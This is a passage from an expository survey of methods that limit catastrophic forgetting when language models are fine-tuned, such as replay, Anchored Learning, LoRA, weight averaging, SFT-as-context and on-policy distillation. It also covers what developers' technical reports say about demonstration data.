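Only developers who control pretraining can use sharpness-aware pretraining. Others have to address forgetting during or after fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they can mix in pretraining text or restrict how much the model changes. Afterwards, they can combine the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Replaying old text

Replay adds text like that of the model's earlier training, as PPO-ptx did for InstructGPT. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used the loss

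L = L(new text) + λ L(replayed text)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. They tried two versions of that term. One is the ordinary pretraining loss, which trains the model to predict the replayed text. The other is KL(original‖current), which trains the model to keep the original model's predictions on that text, right or wrong.

Suppose the original model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "lake" 0.4, and the replayed text has "lake". The ordinary loss pushes the score of "lake" up by 0.6, although the model hasn't forgotten anything. The KL penalty has no effect until the model's predictions drift from the original ones. If the original model generated the text, "lake" appears 40 per cent of the time, so the pushes from the ordinary loss cancel out on average, but they still add noise.

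Pretraining text is often not public, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the start-of-document marker, and it generated passages much like web text, including a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a hardware description language, and tested it on general knowledge, common sense and science.

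The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether the replayed text came from Llama itself or from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the ordinary loss, replaying OLMo's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a second unfamiliar distribution as well as the Verilog.

By default, replay increased the text in each update by a quarter, and it also required generating the extra text and running the original model on it. Replay can also save time by making a high learning rate usable. In very small models, cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting but required about ten times as many updates to learn the new text equally well. Replay prevented most of the forgetting that a high learning rate usually causes.

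### When the model is full

Replay can't preserve everything if the model has no room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 3 bits per parameter, a model with 6 million parameters can store 18 million bits. Suppose learning Spanish takes 5 million bits. If the model's English takes up 10 million, both languages fit, but if it takes up 17 million, only 1 million bits are free, and the model must lose 4 million bits of English to learn all the Spanish. Replay can then change how much of each language is lost, but it can't prevent the loss.

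The researchers saw this pattern in a model of that size. They pretrained one copy on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In a related test, heavily pretrained models reached a target level of Spanish under a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. Under a strong penalty, they failed to reach that level even after 100 passes through the data.

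This lower bound on forgetting was found experimentally, not proved, and the researchers inferred capacity from model size and loss instead of measuring the stored information. Sharpness, which may explain why OLMo-1B became fragile after long pretraining, could also make a heavily trained model forget. But the researchers also trained a small model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. This suggests that capacity was limited, because those models learned both languages together, so forgetting can't explain the result.

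Small models meant to be inexpensive to run may be close to this limit, since developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though replay had a bigger effect than size. Apart from the Llama test, most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer.

### A moving target

A stronger KL penalty did not restore the abilities InstructGPT had lost, but it covered only answers to customers' prompts. Marek's penalty covered general text, which may be why it worked much better.

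Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, see a different problem with a fixed penalty, which is that it keeps pulling the model back however much it has learned. Their alternative, Anchored Learning, uses only the new demonstrations:

1. Train an ordinary SFT model and freeze it.
2. Return to the base model and average its predictions on the demonstrations with those of the SFT model. The result is the "anchor".
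3. Train the model to match the anchor.
4. Compute a new anchor from the updated model and repeat.

Suppose the base model gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.1 and the SFT model gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the first anchor is 0.5. If the model matches each anchor exactly, the next four are 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.875. A fixed target halfway between the two models would stay at 0.5.

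Wang and colleagues prove that each anchor is close to the current model. If α is the SFT model's share of the average,

KL(anchor‖current) ≤ α KL(SFT‖current)

This limits each step but not the total distance, since a model that matched every anchor would end up almost identical to the SFT model on the demonstrations. The bound also doesn't cover other prompts. The theorem therefore can't explain retention, which may come from softer targets that change the weights less during training.

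The main experiments used five rounds and averaged the models' raw output scores, which preserved more general ability than averaging their probabilities. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on synthetic school mathematics, medical calculations and instruction following. The general score is an average over six tests, calculated from the published scores.

| New task | Training | New task score | General score |
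|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 18.4 | 57.1 |
| Mathematics | SFT | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Mathematics | SFT, low learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 |
| Mathematics | Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 |
| Medical calculations | None | 13.3 | 57.1 |
| Medical calculations | SFT | 57.4 | 2.6 |
| Medical calculations | SFT, low learning rate | 54.4 | 47.8 |
| Medical calculations | Anchored Learning | 56.3 | 51.1 |
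| Instruction following | None | 39.8 | 57.1 |
| Instruction following | SFT | 69.4 | 51.6 |
| Instruction following | SFT, low learning rate | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| Instruction following | Anchored Learning | 65.2 | 54.2 |

Some of the damage came from the model using the new answer format on problems it didn't suit. One test problem was to make 78 from the numbers 55, 56 and 77. After mathematics training at the low learning rate, the model began by defining variables, as in its demonstrations, and answered that (55 + 56) × 77 is 78. The model trained with Anchored Learning gave a correct answer, 77 + (56 − 55).

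Anchored Learning had a larger advantage when the model learned the three tasks in sequence. At the end, the model scored 70.0 on mathematics with Anchored Learning and 33.0 with low-rate SFT, though general scores were similar. A fixed KL penalty on the demonstrations, tested at one strength, did badly on both measures, scoring 60.6 on mathematics and 11.9 on general ability. Repeated training on the model's own correct answers kept almost all general ability but raised the mathematics score only to 29.4, probably because the model rarely solved the problems in the first place.

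Anchored Learning takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as SFT, uses more memory, and needs a finished SFT model before it can start.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter freezes them and adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. A higher rank allows more complex changes.

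*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained. It measured retention with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. On programming, full fine-tuning scored 49.7, while adapters of rank 16 and 64 scored 35.8 and 41.7 after four passes through the data. Retention was 41.4 for full fine-tuning and 50.9 for the rank 64 adapter. A rank 256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less.

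The methods differed much less on school mathematics. Rank-256 adapters reached 63.4 and full fine-tuning reached 64.2. After 16 passes, their retention scores were 56.7 and 55.9, respectively. Biderman and colleagues concluded that adapters could offer a better trade-off for programming and full fine-tuning a better one for mathematics.

Earlier work comparing adapters with full fine-tuning chose each method's learning rate by performance on the new task. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared models from all the learning rates they tried, including versions saved partway through training. For every adapter-trained model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced the earlier result that adapters forget less. Evidently, lowering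 the learning rate also makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less.

This result depends on fine-tuning with the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) as in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with other optimisers forgot more. Liu and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, where Biderman's group had already preferred full fine-tuning. Their programming test used GPT-2-small, so it does not refute the strongest evidence for adapters, which comes from programming tests on a larger model.

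Other experiments also show that adapters can reduce forgetting but don't guarantee it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports less forgetting with adapters even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but more at high learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned nearly the same number of new answers with either method. Of the medical questions it had answered correctly before, it got 50.4 per cent wrong after training with an adapter and 46.5 per cent wrong after full fine-tuning. In Marek's tests, a 205-million-parameter model trained with an adapter learned less and forgot more than one trained in full at the same low learning rate.

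A method can reduce forgetting and still produce a less accurate model. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small BERT model learned several tasks in turn. Adapters cut average forgetting from 19.9 to 0.6 points, but the model's final average accuracy was 59.5 per cent with adapters, compared with 64.5 with full fine-tuning, because it had learned less to begin with when using adapters.

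Refinements of LoRA have brought modest gains. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six adapter methods and finds that plain LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings; one of the exceptions used an unusually high learning rate. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a penalty that reduced LoRA's forgetting by roughly 4 points, though stronger versions made the model learn less or learn more slowly.

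### Averaging the weights

A developer who has kept the original model can also blend it with the new one. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

A simple case shows why averaging the old and new weights can help. Suppose the loss on old tasks rises with the square of the distance from the old weights, and the loss on the new task rises with the square of the distance from the new weights. Halfway between them, the model has a quarter of the forgetting and three-quarters of the improvement that it would have at the new weights. Real losses are less regular, and Lin and colleagues instead propose that the two models use partly different features and the averaged model can use both.

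The researchers instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and then aligned it in rounds. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, even though the model was fine-tuned only on its own answers.

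Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, adapters, and distillation from the original model. All of these methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Even when replay used four tokens of pretraining text for every token of alignment data, averaging beat it on common sense and translation, though not on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suspect that the replayed text was too small a sample to cover every ability learned from 1.2 trillion tokens. They also used the ordinary prediction loss for replay, so a KL penalty might have done better.

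Averaging takes very little compute, because a developer can try many values of α on finished models without further training. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2 and report no loss of reward at that setting. This is surprising, because their formula would give the aligned model only one-fifth of the weight in the average.

Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both reward and test scores, so Lin and colleagues developed a version with a different averaging ratio for each third. This version raised the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr-7B-β's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are relative to the aligned model, so they don't measure how much of the alignment tax remained. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't eliminate it.

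### Showing the fine-tuned answer to the original model

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, combine a fine-tuned model and the original model it was trained from by using their text instead of their weights. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then reads the question and that answer and writes the final reply, with instructions to treat the first answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

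They tested 19 pairs of models specialised in mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. All the parents were already instruction-tuned. Fine-tuning had lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. The method recovered 94.2 per cent of the loss on average and kept 92.0 per cent of the gains from fine-tuning. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Models | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | SFT-as-context |
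|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics | Instruction following | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Programming | Instruction following | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | Questions about a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Nutrition | Noticing that the input isn't food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

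The two nutrition measures in the table account for much of the 33.2-point average loss; the average over the other nine is 23.7. Both nutrition measures depend more on how the model responds than on what it knows, and the nutrition models had learned from 40,000 English descriptions of meals to answer everything with another one. The parent model could easily restore the original ways of responding because it had never lost them.

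SFT-as-context can do more than choose between the fine-tuned model's answer and the parent model's. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, such as a ban on capital letters, the fine-tuned models got both the mathematics and the format right 15.1 per cent of the time, and their parent models 21.1 per cent. Always picking the better of the two answers would have scored 27.2 per cent, while SFT-as-context scored 30.7 per cent. A second attempt doesn't explain the gains. In the nutrition tests, a parent model that read its own first answer was no better at estimating nutrients in English meals, and a fine-tuned model that read its own answer still replied in the wrong language.

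The developer has to run two models for every question. For the mathematics and programming models, the parent's reply added between 0.1 and 13 per cent to the tokens written by the fine-tuned model alone, which Tang and colleagues call a modest overhead. On a reading test, the programming models wrote an average of 10,799 tokens before the parent answered in 8, so the method generates a long chain of reasoning even when the parent could have answered directly. For nutrition questions in English, the parent's reply was about twice as long as the fine-tuned model's answer.

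The method also fails when the first answer is harmful. Tang and colleagues paired seven models with versions that other developers had altered to remove their refusals. The original models gave harmful answers to 17.4 per cent of harmful requests, and the altered versions to 71.1 per cent. When the original models read the altered versions' answers before responding, they still gave harmful answers to 62.3 per cent of the requests.

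### Which gains survive a fair comparison

Joshi and colleagues showed that a method for limiting forgetting can look much better than it is when researchers choose the SFT settings only for performance on the new task. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the fairest of these by that standard, since they looked at both learning and forgetting across a range of learning rates. The advantage of adapters disappeared in their tests.

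Replay has also been tested reasonably fairly, though mostly in tiny models. Marek and colleagues varied the learning rate with and without replay and compared models that had learned the new text equally well. Replay still helped when they compared it with adapters and ordinary fine-tuning in the 205-million-parameter model, using a low learning rate for every method to limit forgetting.

The measured benefit of Anchored Learning depends heavily on the baseline. After mathematics training, its general score was 51.6 points higher than that of standard SFT but only 3.7 points higher than that of SFT at a low learning rate. Wang and colleagues tried only two learning rates for SFT, one ten times the other. On instruction following, the higher rate caused some forgetting and the lower one taught the model little, so a rate in between might have matched Anchored Learning. Results from a Llama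 model support the method more strongly. The model scored 99.4 on mathematics with Anchored Learning and 64.8 with low-rate SFT, and its general score was also slightly higher with Anchored Learning.

Lin and colleagues tried three learning rates for their alignment method and used the highest in the main experiments. Their comparison with early stopping partly addresses the concern that this rate caused unnecessary forgetting, because stopping early also gives up some reward to retain more of the model's earlier abilities. But a lower rate might have given a better trade-off than either early stopping or the highest rate.

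Tang and colleagues downloaded 16 of their fine-tuned models and trained the other three at a single learning rate. The 33.2 points therefore measure what these particular models had lost, and gentler training might have avoided part of that loss. This matters less to the method's intended users, who have downloaded a finished model and can't retrain it.

None of these studies included the bar exam, on which even carefully tuned SFT caused substantial forgetting. It would be a harder test for all these remedies.

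## Laboratories' reports of how they now use demonstrations

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers' technical reports cover models more than a hundred times larger. They describe the training and give the finished model's scores, but developers seldom train a second model with one step left out, so it is usually unclear how much each step contributed.

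### Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1

The Llama 2 report shows how the role of demonstrations changed. Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) set aside millions of public examples and got better results from a smaller set that their vendors' annotators wrote. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When they compared 180 of the human answers with the fine-tuned model's own, the model's were often as good, so they moved their annotators to comparing answers and collected over a million preference labels. They also noticed that a model trained on many people's writing learns from the worst of it too, as one would expect from a mode-covering loss.

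In one later round, Meta fine-tuned the model only on the best answers from the previous round's model, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this, though Meta gave no figures.

In 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without demonstrations, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

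For DeepSeek-R1, the team began with SFT on a starter set of a few thousand readable solutions, adapted partly from R1-Zero's outputs with human editing. After a round of RL, they fine-tuned on about 800,000 mostly model-written examples and finished with more RL. Some of the scores were:

| Test | R1-Zero | Starter set only | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Instruction following | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
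| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |

The starter set of demonstrations improved instruction following more than all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had. The final R1 still scored 4.3 points lower than R1-Zero on science, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the demonstrations.

### Models now write most of the answers

Developers have since gone from thousands of demonstrations to millions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes "millions" of SFT examples, with answers from the company's own specialised models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives counts for several categories:

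| Category | Examples | Main author of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, excluding proofs | 3.7 million | Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip design | 1.2 million | People, in open-source code |
| Using a computer terminal | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Programs for graphics chips | 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B |

These come to almost 9 million examples. At the earlier hypothetical budget's rate of $255 per expert answer, having people write them would have cost about $2.3 billion. The chip designs reverse the usual arrangement, because people had already written the code and models wrote the tasks for it, for example by inserting bugs for the trained model to fix.

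It still matters which model writes the demonstrations. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia replaced DeepSeek V4 Pro with Kimi K3 as the main source of reasoning solutions. Performance had mostly stopped improving after one pass through the old solutions, but it kept improving over several passes through the new ones. The researchers suspect that a smaller model takes longer to learn from Kimi K3's denser reasoning. Learning from long mathematics solutions was similarly slow in the experiments by Ren, Wang and colleagues.

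Some developers also include mistakes in the demonstrations, which should reduce exposure bias. In Nvidia's chat data, the assistant's earlier replies in a conversation are sometimes deliberately mediocre, and the loss covers only the last reply. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes keeping errors in the records of agents' work but leaving them out of the loss, so that the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them.

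GLM-5's developers still pay for expert writing, but they use it during RL as an example of good style. They had noticed that models optimised only on model-written text become verbose and formulaic. Expert demonstrations are useful here because they differ from the model's own text.

SFT can also come after RL and use a very large amount of data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a round of SFT to fix weaknesses found after RL. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained on 330 billion tokens in this round, more than were used in all of GPT-3's pretraining (about 300 billion).

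### Why developers train specialists

After SFT, developers use RL to improve a model at mathematics, programming, conversation and other skills, but gains in one area can undo gains in another. Nvidia first tried to avoid this by training on all the tasks at once, which helps prevent regressions on individual tasks, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). By the time of Nemotron 3 Ultra, there were so many kinds of task that each update included only a few examples of each, which weakened the training signal.

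The alternative is to train a separate specialist for each area and then combine them, usually by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and the specialists grade every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, each trained by SFT and then RL, and a final distillation that replaced the previous model's mixed RL stage. According to the paper, this largely avoids the performance loss often seen with mixed RL or with merging weights.

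Other developers have adopted similar pipelines. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 through SFT before training nine specialists, according to Diogenes / Oratis in *Kimi K3*. The specialists covered three areas at three levels of reasoning effort, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agent work and one for helpfulness and safety.

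GLM-5 has the clearest statement about forgetting. Its developers ran several RL stages in sequence, each with a different goal, and found that this can gradually degrade earlier skills. To reverse the loss, they added a final distillation stage in which saved versions of the model from earlier stages acted as teachers. RL caused this forgetting, although it had caused very little in the smaller experiments, where models trained on a single task.

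### How on-policy distillation combines them

Nemotron 3.5 Super is a good example. Its developers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then ran 120 updates of RL on a broad mixture of tasks.
2. They trained copies of the result into specialists, including ones for agent work, reasoning, conversation and vision.
3. They took another copy as the student, gave it a prompt from one area and had it write an answer.
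4. The specialist for that area read the answer and calculated the probability it would have given each token.
5. An update made the student more likely to write the tokens that the specialist rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write those it rated lower.

The weight for each token in step 5 is

A = log p(token | specialist) − log p(token | student)

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2. If the specialist gives it 0.6, the weight is log 3, or 1.10, and the update makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the weight is −1.39. If the two probabilities are equal, the weight is zero. Averaged over the student's answers, these updates reduce KL(student‖specialist).

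Unlike the teacher in SDFT, the specialists have learned new skills through their own training and don't need to see a demonstration. Nobody has to check whether the student's answer is correct.

The weight above is a noisy estimate because it depends only on the token the student sampled. DeepSeek's team found that this often made training unstable, so they compared the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead. Motif 3's developers kept the single-token estimate, which takes less compute.

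Distillation can cause regressions too. Nvidia's researchers saw some scores peak within a few updates and then fall, so they split the process into two stages and put the skills learned quickly in the first. They also sent some prompts to a "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the student from the start of the stage. This works much like the KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used with replayed text. In the second stage, the researchers switched the prompts for reasoning and agent work to the anchor so that the student would keep what it had just learned.

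The two stages together used 70 updates and about 56,000 student answers, far fewer than the millions of demonstrations in SFT.

### What the student keeps

Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, gives scores from before and after distillation:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
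| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Hard prompts (Arena-Hard) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its mathematics teacher and nearly matched its software teacher, but it closed only about a third of the gap with its search teacher. It also got worse at creative writing, where its teacher was the original student.

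The search teacher was the only one in the report's comparison trained by SFT rather than RL, which may be why so little of its skill carried over. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *No Pain, More Gain* that a student can fail to recover some skills when its teachers have had different kinds of training. The student learns only from answers it writes itself, so if it never tries a teacher's strategy, the teacher cannot reward it. A demonstration would show the student that strategy.

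In a later paper on the method, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, also give results for MiMo-V2-Flash, but their table leaves out web search and creative writing, where the student did worst against its teachers. Their paper does contain something rare, a controlled comparison on a fairly large model. They took a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned it, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and combined these skills in several ways. The table shows the average share of the specialists' gains that the final model achieved:

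| Method | Share of gains |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| RL on all three areas together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| RL on one area after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

SFT slightly exceeded the specialist on instruction following but achieved only 65 per cent of the gain in software engineering. It solved 23 fewer of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified than on-policy distillation did. During sequential RL, mathematics scores fell while the model trained on software engineering. GLM-5's developers reported the same kind of regression.

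Ma and several of his co-authors work for Xiaomi, which uses the method in its own models, and they tested only the three areas they trained. SFT has done better in later comparisons. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), researchers trained specialists from the student's own starting point and kept at most one correct answer per prompt for SFT. SFT and on-policy distillation recovered similar amounts of skill. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a similar finding for well-tuned training on fixed answers, and adds that merging weights recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the combined weights directly, layer by layer, without any training.

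The methods' results differed when the teachers were larger models. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, SFT passed on more of these teachers' skill than on-policy distillation did, but the student lost 14.8 points outside the trained areas, compared with 3.3 under on-policy distillation.

The mismatch explanation predicts this result. A specialist that started as a copy of the student still writes much like it, so its answers are almost on-policy and SFT does little harm. A larger model's answers differ more from the student's own, though gentler training settings might still have prevented much of the harm.

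On-policy distillation also has trouble when the specialist models have moved far from the student. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), which tests such specialists, the strongest earlier method recovered 79.8 per cent of their average gain. A new recipe recovered 97.0 per cent by starting from merged weights, concentrating on problems that the specialists solved and the student didn't, and anchoring the student to a frozen copy.

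Large developers also use on-policy distillation to make small models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Qwen3 as an example of large teachers training small students. Qwen's developers reported in 2025 that they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fixed answers from larger models, which brought it to 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Further training with RL raised its score to 67.6 per cent. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent, with about a tenth of the computing time that RL took.

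### Demonstrations before fine-tuning begins

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to expose the base model to demonstrations before SFT. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict text, but the text is more carefully chosen and includes questions with answers, worked problems and records of agents using tools.

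*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding specialised data late in pretraining, while the learning rate was falling, improved many benchmark scores. The corresponding mixture for the next model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), has 100 billion tokens. About 1.1 billion come from Tulu 3, a collection of demonstrations made for SFT, and 5 billion from Flan, a large set of tasks rewritten as instructions. Together, these two sources contain roughly 10,000 times as much text as InstructGPT's demonstrations. The developers also ran SFT on models trained with candidate mixtures to help them choose one.

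GLM-5's midtraining has three phases, of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion tokens, and the later phases include more synthetic agent records. DeepSeek-V4's developers also added agent data during midtraining to improve programming. In K2-Horizon, the boundary between midtraining and SFT has nearly disappeared, since SFT mostly keeps the settings of the last midtraining phase.

None of this shows that midtraining reduces forgetting. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports a controlled test of this on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained the models on web text, midtrained each on one of five mixtures (code, mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web pages), then ran SFT. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on web text the models had not seen.

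Midtraining helped most with code and mathematics, which look least like ordinary web pages. There, models learned the new task better and forgot less than models that had switched entirely to the specialised text. Introducing the specialised text earlier mattered more than changing its share of the mixture. The models were small, and a low loss on web pages doesn't guarantee that a model can still translate or follow instructions.

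Midtraining also complicates before-and-after tests. A modern base model may already have been trained on billions of tokens of demonstrations, so comparing it with the finished assistant no longer measures the full effect of training on them. Any damage the demonstrations did to the model's abilities in midtraining would already have lowered the "before" score.

### What the reports leave out

Even detailed reports leave out information about the cost of demonstrations. *DeepSeek-V4* covers the SFT of its specialists in a phrase and doesn't give the number of examples. *GLM-5* lists the kinds of demonstrations but not how many there were of each. Reports seldom include spending on data. They also seldom mention rejected SFT runs, so an outsider can't tell how many attempts a successful recipe took.

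The reports also don't settle the dispute over tuning. MiMo-V2-Flash reports a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, the rate that caused severe forgetting in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Nemotron 3.5 Super reports 1 × 10⁻⁵, the gentler rate. A safe rate depends on the model, the batch size and the data, so these numbers are weak evidence without a second run of the same model at another rate.

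OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) mentions data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists data from paid contractors and data-labelling services, as well as data generated within the company. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists SFT as a training stage and describes using the model to help check the data. None of the three documents gives the number of demonstrations or separates human answers from synthetic ones.

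The origin of synthetic data is also hard to trace. Motif 3's developers built their SFT data mainly from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, in which other companies' models wrote many of the answers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* raises the possibility that Kimi K3 learned from a stronger model's outputs, because Kimi K3 did much worse at cybersecurity and mathematics than its benchmark scores suggest. That is speculation, since uneven abilities can have other causes.

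People still contribute to data that developers call synthetic. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's office-work specialist, Nvidia used professional assignments from the data company AfterQuery and had a strong model carry them out. People also wrote the strategies that its simulated users follow in conversation, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. GLM-5's developers worked with annotation vendors on science questions for RL. A count of human-written answers would exclude all this work, and the developers don't report how many hours it took.
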